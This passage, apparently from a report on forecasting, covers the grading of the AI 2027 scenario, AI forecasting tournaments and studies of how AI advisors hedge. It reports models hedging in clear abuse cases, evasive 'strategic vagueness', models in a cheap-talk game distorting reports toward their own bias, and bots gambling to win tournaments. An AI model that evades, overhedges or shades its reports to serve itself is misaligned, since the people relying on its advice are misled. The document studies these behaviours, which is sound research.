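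The authors graded the story's descriptive claims more loosely and found most of them on pace. For example, they had predicted that coding agents would take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack. Agents did work more independently, though not especially through Slack, and the authors judged the prediction right in spirit. They also admitted that a passage about companies training models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. One reader objected that they had never defined "frequently" in a claim about updating models.

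### Other graders of the same story

Outside graders were not always stricter. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and that reality was about a month behind. That conclusion can't be right for SWE-bench, where the best score was still below 85% at the end of the year.

An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In 2026 its status list looked like this:

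| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's author reports that 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the 22 that are emerging or can't be tested yet raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87%. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%. All three percentages are correct, which is a good reason to publish the whole list. AI agents gather the tracker's evidence every week and a person approves each change of status, which is more cautious than the arrangement with o3-mini.

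The forecasting company FutureSearch had contributed its own, slower forecasts to the original project. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters finds many parallels with the news but admits that it's "hard to evaluate a story for accuracy", with no way to measure how many details were right or how close they were. Some of the parallels are rather loose. In the story, an AI company sidelines employees who sympathize with AI safety, whereas in reality the US government blacklisted an entire company, Anthropic, after it refused to drop certain limits on how its AI could be used. The forecaster found the political logic similar, but a stricter grader could easily call this a miss.

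The same event can count as early or late, depending on which part of the scenario it is matched with. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, an ability that came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch matches this with a passage about a fictional model called Agent-1, which becomes a good hacker in late 2025, so reality was a few months behind the story. The tracker matches it with Agent-2, in early 2027, which puts reality most of a year ahead.

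In March 2026, a reader of the authors' grading asked GPT-5.4 Pro to grade the scenario with a single figure. The model gave 70%, close to the authors' 65%. The authors' figure was already public, so the agreement doesn't show that the model could have graded the scenario independently.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. Part of the increase may come from dropping the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss, and about computing power in late 2025. They conceded that the story's section on China in mid-2026 looked like a miss, since the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. Their biggest numerical error was on how prominent AI would be in the public mind, though they wondered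 whether they had picked the wrong survey question, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. They may well be right, but calling the test unfair is also one of the defenses that Tetlock's experts used after a miss.

By November, the AI-driven speedup in AI progress, an important measure, was five months ahead of the scenario, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But the speedup is closely related to the measure that had scored 17% in February.

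The authors' probability forecasts did much worse here than their story. Three months earlier, even the fastest of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup this large by November. If METR is right, a forecast of 4% gets a Brier score of 0.92, nearly the worst possible. This counts in favor of writing scenarios, since the 2025 story had described something that the later calculations almost ruled out. However, the story would have faced no comparable penalty if the speedup had not happened.

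Progress can also fall behind a scenario while still exceeding what people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it too, and the slightly too optimistic forecasts came mostly from AI company leaders. A scenario that ran somewhat fast could therefore still have been more accurate than most forecasts.

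### The most likely year and the median

Suppose 2027 passes without the AI coders in the story. The story's date would be wrong, but its authors might not be. A forecaster's beliefs about when something will arrive could look like this (the figures are invented):

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving in that year | 8% | 20% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 40% |
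| Chance of having arrived by the end of it | 8% | 28% | 42% | 52% | 60% | |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2029. This forecaster can honestly set a story in 2027 while believing there is a 72% chance that nothing happens by the end of that year. If nothing happens, the forecast scores 0.08 on the yes/no question of arrival by the end of 2027, which is very good. Someone who read the story as a 90% forecast would score it 0.81.

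*AI 2027* kept 2027 as its date even though Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by co-author Scott Alexander. The other co-authors had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The date stayed because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because it would have been "annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning roughly a 20% chance of things going at least that fast. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the technical forecast published with the scenario, gave three medians for a superhuman coder: 2028, 2030 and 2033.

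Anyone who looked could find the medians, so the authors can't have invented them later as an excuse. But most readers remember the year in the title. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, a note on the scenario's website explained that 2027 had been the mode, or most likely year. Newspapers later compared that year with Kokotajlo's new median and overstated how much his forecast had changed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* called the comparison wrong, but admitted that its authors hadn't reported their old medians very prominently.

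Some readers find it a little disingenuous to build a scenario around the most likely year when nearly all of its writers expect a later one. One of the writers has replied that this is fine if the year falls between about the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it. That seems a reasonable rule, although being open about it should probably include stating the median near the title.

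Setting a scenario in the most likely year also doesn't make its whole story the most likely one. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had aimed for what was most likely on the big questions, such as government involvement, though there was some room to debate whether the timing was "the median or the mode or whatever". They then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely, including the exact goals that the AI develops. A grader shouldn't count these illustrative details against the team when they fail or in its favor when they come true, but reports of eerie parallels rarely exclude them. The team can't call the whole story an illustration, however, because the scenario's introduction gives predictive accuracy as the goal.

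The story's date is fixed, but its authors' forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for roughly the same milestone had slipped to late 2029 by January 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it up to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. A grade for the document is therefore weak evidence of how good the authors' judgment was at any particular time.

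Kokotajlo and Lifland's August forecasts are much easier to grade. They predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland gave it a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. If it hasn't arrived by mid-2030, that will count heavily against Kokotajlo's forecast but hardly at all against Lifland's. However, the forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so neither could be scored if a government slowed it down.

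### A list of predictions instead of a story

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten separate predictions for the next twelve months, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The following year, the authors grade them as hits, partials or misses, give a reason for every verdict, and don't edit the original wording. By the 2026 edition, they had graded 69 predictions: 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partials.

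This format removes some of the difficulties with stories. The writers choose the claims before anyone knows the outcome, so a grader can't pick out the sentences that happened to come true. The writers also hold themselves to their deadlines. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, and a year later they marked this as a miss, although it came true soon afterwards. Most of their misses were predictions that came true late, and they accept being marked wrong for these because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

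They still grade themselves, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partials. Of the ten predictions from 2025, the latest year, two were hits, three were misses and five were partials, so the year's score is 20% if partials get no credit and 45% if they get half.

The predictions also come without probabilities, so nobody can say how good a 48% hit rate is. If the authors had given every prediction a 50% chance, they would have been well calibrated. At 80% each, they would have been badly overconfident. Their average Brier score would have been 0.35 with partials counted as failures, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The authors reasonably argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions were of unusual events. If such events happen only 20% of the time, a forecaster with no special knowledge would have had about 14 hits instead of 33.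 But the 20% is only a guess, and anyone who estimates it now already knows how the predictions turned out.

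## How deployed AI systems answer questions about the future

The State of AI Report contains predictions deliberately written so that they could fail by a certain date. People who consult an AI advisor often don't ask for a probability or a deadline, so the form of the answer depends on the model. Figures on how often models then answer with scenarios are hard to find, but researchers have measured how much models hedge when they give advice and what their probability words mean.

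### Advice on 11,565 posts

The largest comparison, *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026), uses 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where readers vote on each other's answers. Van Nuenen gave four AI models the text of each post with no other instructions and compared their advice with the highest-voted substantial comment.

The measures are based on word counts. One is the share of confident words ("definitely", "clearly") among all words that express confidence or doubt ("might", "perhaps"). Another is the share of words about leaving ("break up", "walk away") among all words about leaving or staying ("communicate", "work on").

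| | Top comment | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | DeepSeek v3.2 | Ministral 8B | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident words, all posts | 42% | 26% | 28% | 16% | 15% |
| Leaving words, all posts | 58% | 37% | 40% | 20% | 22% |
| Leaving words, 153 clearest posts | 87% | 57% | 56% | 34% | 37% |

The clearest posts are those where at least 70% of the substantial comments leaned toward leaving, mostly because of abuse, infidelity or threats to someone's safety. On a post about a partner who tracked the writer's location and restricted her friendships, the top comment began "This is textbook abuse. Leave." A model asked whether she had tried an open conversation about how his behavior made her feel.

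In the 891 posts where all four models classified the situation as harmful, only 39% of the models' words about leaving or staying were about leaving, compared with 64% of the commenters'. The models also used about nine times as much hedging language as the commenters.

Van Nuenen concludes that models have a ceiling on how directive they will be, however clear the situation is. The models did keep hedging in clear cases, but the table suggests a proportional discount more than a ceiling. Between all posts and the clearest ones, the share of leaving words rose by about half for both the commenters (from 58% to 87%) and the models (from 30% to 46% on average).

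It's also unclear which advice was better, because nobody knows how these relationships turned out, the commenters heard only one side, and voters on this forum reward blunt answers. The four models van Nuenen used in January 2026 were small or inexpensive, and stronger models may behave differently. If an AI advisor treated the mineral question the same way, it would describe the danger of a ban quite accurately and then suggest that the purchasing manager talk it over with the supplier.

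### "Strategic vagueness"

Critics of scenario framing suspect it of what *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) calls "strategic vagueness". The paper defines this as answering a complex or controversial question in ambiguous or overly cautious language, such as "it depends" or "many factors could be involved". Such an answer appears to engage with the question but leaves the user to work out what it means. According to the definition, the goal is to avoid accountability and steer the user's interpretation "without making falsifiable claims".

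In a case study, researchers wrote prompts likely to produce strategically vague answers, tested five of the prompts on three publicly available models, and had three people label the results. Every model gave at least one strategically vague answer, though not on every prompt or every run. The study shows that such answers occur, but not how often they occur in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the prompts to bring them out.

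The labelers also could see only the text, but the definition includes a goal, which the text may not reveal. An answer such as "It depends on the ministry" could be evasive or honest.

### What models mean by "likely"

An answer without percentages may still contain words such as "likely". These words are useful if the advisor and the reader understand them the same way. Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed about what such words meant, and AI models add another source of disagreement.

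In a University of Southern California study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) asked models to assign probabilities to 17 phrases expressing uncertainty and compared the results with the answers of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, the university's account of the version published in a journal in 2026, puts the number at 13. People and models agreed well on phrases like "almost certain" and "about even", and less well on the words in between. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while the reader takes it to mean 65%.

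A gap of that size has a fairly small effect on accuracy for a single question. If the advisor is right that licensing has an 80% chance, a manager who hears 65% has an expected Brier score of about 0.18 instead of 0.16. But the gap could matter a lot to a manager whose decision depends on whether the chance is above 70%.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could choose the right phrase for a known probability. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and asked whether the next would "almost certainly", "likely" or "maybe" be below 99, with two further options for lower probabilities. GPT-4 did better than random choice, but it tended to keep the same phrase as the probability rose across a series of questions, so a reader could not have noticed the change.

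Tang and colleagues tested old models. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions of probability and found that the models followed human usage quite closely. All the models ranked the expressions in the usual order, although on average they gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities than people do. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tang and colleagues counted statistically significant differences, some of only 5 percentage points, and compared the models with a different group of people.

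Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. Four of the smaller models did no better than a model that always answered 50, which would be off by 25 points on average.

Agreeing on what a word means doesn't guarantee that a model uses it when it should. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer science questions using confidence phrases from a list, then calculated the probability for each phrase that best matched how often the answers were right.

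| Phrase | What people take it to mean | What it was worth from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

On these figures, a reader should trust GPT-4o more when it writes "I think" than when it writes "almost certain". Someone who took "very likely" at its usual value would get an expected Brier score of 0.48, nearly twice as bad as answering 50% every time. The exact numbers are doubtful, because the value of zero for "likely" probably means that the model rarely used the word, and several unrelated phrases have identical values. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the figures come from a science quiz rather than from forecasts.

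### Reading "plausible"

Scenario answers rely heavily on the word "plausible", which neither Tang and colleagues nor Petridis and colleagues tested. The closest word they tested was "possible", which produced the largest difference between models and people in the newer study. Models took it to mean about 51% on average, and people about 37%. The human average is misleading, because people tend to split into two groups, one that takes "possible" to mean close to 0% and another about 50%.

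If readers also disagree about what "plausible" means, two managers could read the same paragraph about a ban and make opposite decisions. With a 25% threshold for buying the stockpile, a manager from the first group would not buy it and one from the second group would. The advisor may have meant a 20% chance, or only that a ban could happen, which is how scenario planners use the word.

The problem gets worse when all three futures are plausible. At 37% each, their probabilities add up to 111%, and at 51% each, to 153%. A careful reader who scales them back to 100% ends up giving the three futures equal weight, as some readers did with the IPCC's scenarios.

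### Tools that generate scenarios

Some developers build software specifically to write scenarios. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a recent example, a logic program rather than a language model. The user lists the actors, what each wants, and the events that could happen, with the conditions and effects of each event. The program then searches every sequence of events up to a chosen length and returns one story for each different ending.

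A story has to pass four tests, all adapted from scenario planning:

- It is plausible if every action serves the actor's aims or responds to an earlier event, and the events connect.
- It is consistent if it contains no contradictions, such as an embargo by a cartel that has already split up.
- It is relevant if it changes something the organization cares about.
- It is challenging if it doesn't end with everything as expected.

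None of the tests measures likelihood, and the last one can even remove the most likely future. If the user expected the present rules for the mineral to stay in place, the tool would never return "no change", even though the original numerical answer gave that outcome a 30% chance. The experts Tetlock studied already predicted too much change, and a tool like this would do little to correct that.

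Abdelwahed and colleagues compared some of the stories with events. They gave the program the state of relations between six countries on January 1, 2021, and allowed it five events. Of the 15 pairs of countries, five were at war in at least one of its eight stories. Three of those five pairs (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States) had exchanged strikes by the start of 2026, and none of the other ten had. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three.

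Random picking is too easy a comparison. The news data used to set up the program already marked seven pairs as hostile or tense, including all three that went to war. Compared with that list, the program saved its user two false alarms. The researchers also chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened, and they present the result as an illustration, not a separate test. In the story that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for help, so a correct ending is little evidence that the program got the preceding events right.

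The second example, about a European manufacturer whose parts come through the Suez Canal, is closer to the mineral buyer's problem. The stories included a closed canal and container ships taking another route, both of which happened. They did not include the production stops of January 2024, which a manufacturer would most want to know about.

Other tools use different standards. IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor, described by Abdelwahed and colleagues, uses estimated likelihoods to score possible stories before grouping them. Older methods look for consistent combinations of developments. Researchers have also had language models draft scenarios, which read smoothly but often contradict themselves. A tool can do well on consistency and variety even if no one has found out whether a different set of stories would have served its users better.

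### A withdrawn scorecard

World Monitor publishes AI forecasts of political and economic events. In July 2026 its founder published a scorecard of those forecasts in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026). The company was supposed to record each claim, its probability and its resolution criteria at the start, and not change them afterward. The scorecard covered 32 forecasts and reported a Brier score slightly better than assigning 50% to every claim would have produced.

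On October 7 Habib withdrew the figures. An audit had found that the company's system recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some using a later probability instead of the one first published. The last error is particularly serious because the forecaster had more time to see what was going to happen before giving the later probability.

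According to the same withdrawn figures, the company had declared 92 of the 124 resolved forecasts void because their criteria were too vague to judge, though that count may also be wrong.

The episode doesn't make scenarios look better by comparison, because the auditors could find these mistakes only by checking dated probabilities against outcomes.

### What developers ask of their models

In the version of its constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to generally avoid being deliberately vague, but allows them to decline a question openly. This would rule out a model using scenarios to hide a forecast, but not using them because it has no useful forecast to give.

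OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the part on honesty, which asks models to be truthful about what they know and what they're uncertain about. Another of the five values is helping people understand and choose for themselves. An advisor could reasonably cite that value to justify either laying out three futures or giving the manager the percentages needed to decide about the stockpile.

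The revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so how models hedge probably won't change suddenly. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report. Because the rules describe only what developers intend, finding out how models actually answer users requires observing them.

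### Why a model might answer in scenarios

The simplest reason AI advisors offer scenarios is that users ask for them. A manager who asks what might happen to the mineral supply has asked for scenarios, so an advisor that provides them is following instructions. Van Nuenen's study provides some direct evidence that requests affect how models answer. When the models were prompted to answer 500 posts like a commenter on the forum, the gap between models and commenters shrank by 48% for hedging and by 38% for recommending leaving. So the models could write more directly than they did by default. They didn't copy the commenters in every respect, since they also became even more inclined to validate the writer's feelings instead of endorsing action.

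Real uncertainty is harder to rule out as an explanation for the hedging. All four models classified 891 posts as harmful, which suggests that doubt about what was happening can't explain all of it. But a model can confidently classify a partner as controlling and still be uncertain whether leaving this week is safe. Forecasting involves more of this uncertainty about outcomes. An advisor with all the public information about the trade ministry may still have good reason to be uncertain about what the ministry will do.

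The style of the training text probably explains some of how models use probability words. Petridis and colleagues found the same ordering of these words in nearly every model, whatever its size or developer, which suggests the models all learned it from ordinary writing. Kejriwal likewise suggests that models average over conflicting uses of words like "likely". Neither finding shows whether models also learned from consultants' reports to leave out probabilities altogether.

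The remaining two causes are developers' caution and rewards for pleasing the people who rate answers. Van Nuenen thinks safety training is the most plausible explanation for the hedging, but concedes that the study can't separate its effect from that of the training text or the general design of AI assistants. DeepSeek's share of leaving words was nearly twice that of GPT-4.1-nano, so the strength of hedging varies between models. But the two models differ in size, data and training, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

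Raters who prefer balanced answers and a company that fears complaints would both push a model to answer questions about the future with the same three paragraphs of scenarios. To separate the two causes, researchers would need versions of one model from before and after each stage of training, or experiments that vary how much a model is rewarded for vague answers.

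## Controlled tests of whether AI advisors turn vague

Leaving out percentages harms the user only if the percentages would have been good. If language models forecast no better than equal weights, the mineral buyer loses nothing by getting three scenarios without probabilities. Researchers can test the models' forecasting by requiring probabilities and comparing them with the outcomes. To test whether a model is evasive, they can give it an incentive to be vague and see whether its answers become vague.

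### Forecasts on live questions

Since 2024, Metaculus has run tournaments in which bots built on language models answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters. One question from spring 2026 asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. The organizers hide the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. They then score a team of the ten best bots against a team of the professionals, with zero meaning that the teams did equally well.

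| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes/no question, a 20-point lead is roughly the difference between assigning 61% and 50% to the actual outcome, while a 0.26-point lead is the difference between 50.1% and 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) treats the summer result as a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time.

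The professionals still did better as individuals, taking the top four places in summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. This matters to a manager who consults one AI advisor rather than a team of ten. Adding more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In spring, the bots did worst on multiple-choice questions, the format the mineral question would take, but only nine questions were of that type.

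Metaculus also enters its own bots, which all use the same prompt. Before giving a probability on a yes/no question, each bot has to describe what happens if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in "no" and a scenario that ends in "yes". The Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to do much the same. The tournament can't show whether the scenarios help, because no bot went without them. But the 65 bots forecast on an average of 307 out of 327 questions, so bots usually give a number when plainly asked for one.

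In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026, he thought they were close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but standings in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, supported his view. Bots held five of the top ten places at the time, and AFP later reported that they had finished first and second.

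ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, has produced similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines several models' forecasts. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events. Another 17 entries were ahead on a preliminary list covering only questions generated from databases.

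The human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. The institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from those answers since, which it says becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from the company that employs the superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. It argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the news doesn't justify a change. That is a fair concern about questions taken from prediction markets. The company also points out that the Metaculus professionals had won every contest "by a large margin", but this is not true of the 2026 results.

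*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a tournament that is closer to business advice. It used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and picked the one that would raise more. The researchers gave the same task to 346 managers. Three investors with MBAs also ranked the projects, under supervision and without access to technology.

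When the fundraising ended, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had put about 79% of project pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best person. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual one, while the correlations for people ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Neither averaging across models nor combining them with people improved on the best model. The sample was small, with thirty projects from one website.

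The tournament scored rankings, not probabilities. If an advisor ranks a ban last, the mineral buyer still doesn't know whether the chance of a ban is 5% or 30%, and the stockpile depends on that. But a ranking can be wrong, so even if an AI advisor only listed its scenarios in order of likelihood, the manager could count how often the first one happened.

These results make it hard to defend scenario framing by arguing that AI systems can't produce useful probabilities, at least for questions that resolve within months. The mineral question runs for a year, longer than most of the questions here, and an ordinary chatbot may do worse than a system built for forecasting.

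### Leakage in tests on past events

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often test a new model on questions about past events and ask it to answer as if the events hadn't happened yet. The risk is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model before it answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens.

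The model may have learned the outcome in training, because the cutoff dates that developers publish are only approximate. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the right date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15, which officials had announced only on November 8. (They concede that it could have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.)

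Search engines can also reveal later information when results are limited by date. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Another search, limited to January through September 2024, found a page supposedly from January that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October.

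A model can sometimes infer the answer to a question from its inclusion in a graded test. Suppose that in June a forecasting site asks whether a country will restrict mineral exports within twelve months, and in December a researcher builds a test from questions that have already resolved. If the test includes this question, the country must have imposed restrictions, because the question could not resolve to "no" until the following June. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason.

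Live questions avoid these problems because nobody knows the outcome when the model answers, so Epoch AI, a research group, sees no risk of training contamination in ForecastBench. A system can still copy other people's forecasts if it can find them, so Metaculus hides the professionals' answers. A system can also gamble. If dozens of questions depend on one election, a bot that treats a 50/50 race as settled will score very well half the time and very badly otherwise, which gives it a better chance of first place than honest forecasts would.

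In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search. They counted events from June 30, 2025 onward as safely after the four Claude models' training, but they list later cutoffs for three of those models, including one in January 2026. Some of the answers could therefore have been in those models' training data.

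Even with that possible help, the Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192, only modestly better than the score of about 0.216 they would have got by giving every question the overall frequency of "yes". This suggests that much of the best live systems' accuracy comes from reading the news, although the questions differ too much for a direct comparison. A manager has reason to be wary of a percentage from a chatbot that hasn't looked anything up.

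### Asking for a story instead of a forecast

An older experiment tested whether models forecast worse when the prompt asks for fiction. The idea came from a report that GPT-4 was good at naming Grammy winners when it wrote a scene about a family watching the ceremony. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave twelve models 334 Metaculus questions from the summer of 2024, with the same news summaries whether or not the prompt asked for fiction.

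The direct prompt told the model to reason like a superforecaster, then give a range and a probability. The narrative prompt asked for a movie script of under 150 words, set the day after the question resolved. In it, the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened and state the probability that their models had given. These are the Brier scores for half of the models:

| Model | Direct prompt | Narrative prompt |
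|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Eleven of the twelve models did worse with the story, while Qwen3-235B did slightly better. On another 130 questions from later that year, ten of the twelve did worse. With the narrative prompt, the two Claude models also became very underconfident, assigning probabilities of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

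This does not show that scenarios make models vague, because both prompts required a percentage, so models had no option to leave it out. The prompts also differed in more than form. The direct one included an instruction to reason carefully, while the script left little room for reasoning and described the forecasters as never wrong.

Lu's comparison with human experts also needs correcting. The paper compares the experts' median score across questions, 0.0225, with o3's average, 0.1352, and concludes that the experts were far ahead. The experts' average was 0.1573 on the 157 questions they answered, so these figures don't show that they beat o3.

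### A game with a biased advisor

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested something closer to evasion. Language models played the sender in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game, the role of the advisor who wants the manager to stockpile slightly more than the right share. Each model received a number between 0 and 1, the payoff rule and a bias of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12, and was told to write one short message to the receiver.

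The researchers tested eight models, including four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Of the three basic prompts, one presented the game neutrally, one told the model to maximize its payoff, and one stressed accuracy and honesty. Two further prompts specified how many intervals to use, and one of these deliberately gave an impossible number. With 200 numbers for each combination and some extra runs, there were 39,569 calls in total. The pooled results exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its messages.

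To measure how much the messages revealed, the researchers divided the range into 20 equal parts and calculated how far a message narrowed down which part the number was in. A score of 1 means completely and 0 means not at all. With the three basic prompts, the results were:

| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
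|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as they would in the theory's most informative equilibrium. They gave specific numbers rather than intervals, typically the true number plus the bias, so an advisor who knew the right share was 34% and wanted 4 points more would write "0.38".

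Only a receiver who has seen enough messages to notice the constant gap can correct for this exaggeration, as the receiver in the benchmark could. A manager consulting the advisor for the first time would buy 4 points too much. Stressing honesty in the prompt made little difference. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of all reports were within 0.002 of the true number plus the bias, and about a third of those reports came from the honesty prompt. So the models avoided vagueness, but they weren't honest in the ordinary sense.

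Some of the models were capable of being vague in the way the theory describes. When the prompt gave the correct number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, did so in 20% to 64%, and the older models almost never did.

It's less clear whether the models calculated the intervals. When given an impossible number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of messages, which suggests it was calculating something. GPT-5.5 almost never did this and generally used labels that fitted the wrong number. It might have been calculating before, or it might have been applying a familiar formula to whatever number it was given.

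The result doesn't rule out that AI advisors turn vague, because vagueness gave them no advantage in this game. The receiver was a statistical program that learned from the model's own messages what each one meant. Against such a receiver, a sender with a bias of 0.04 loses only about a ninth as much by revealing everything as by using the equilibrium intervals. Telling the models how many intervals to use left them worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown what the models would do "where vagueness pays", and say they would test that next.

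### How a scoring program mistook precision for vagueness

The study's original scoring program shows how measuring vagueness can go wrong. It treated the first number in each message as an estimate, which worked for a message like "0.38". But it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on the same scale.

The problem was most visible with GPT-5.5. At a bias of 0.01, it stated the seven equilibrium intervals to six decimal places in 80% of its messages, but the program classified it as a sender that used only two intervals and revealed very little, with an information score of 0.17. After the researchers wrote separate rules for numbers, intervals and labels, the score rose to 0.54, about what the theory predicts. They also added a simple check, without a statistical model, of whether the text contained a correct interval.

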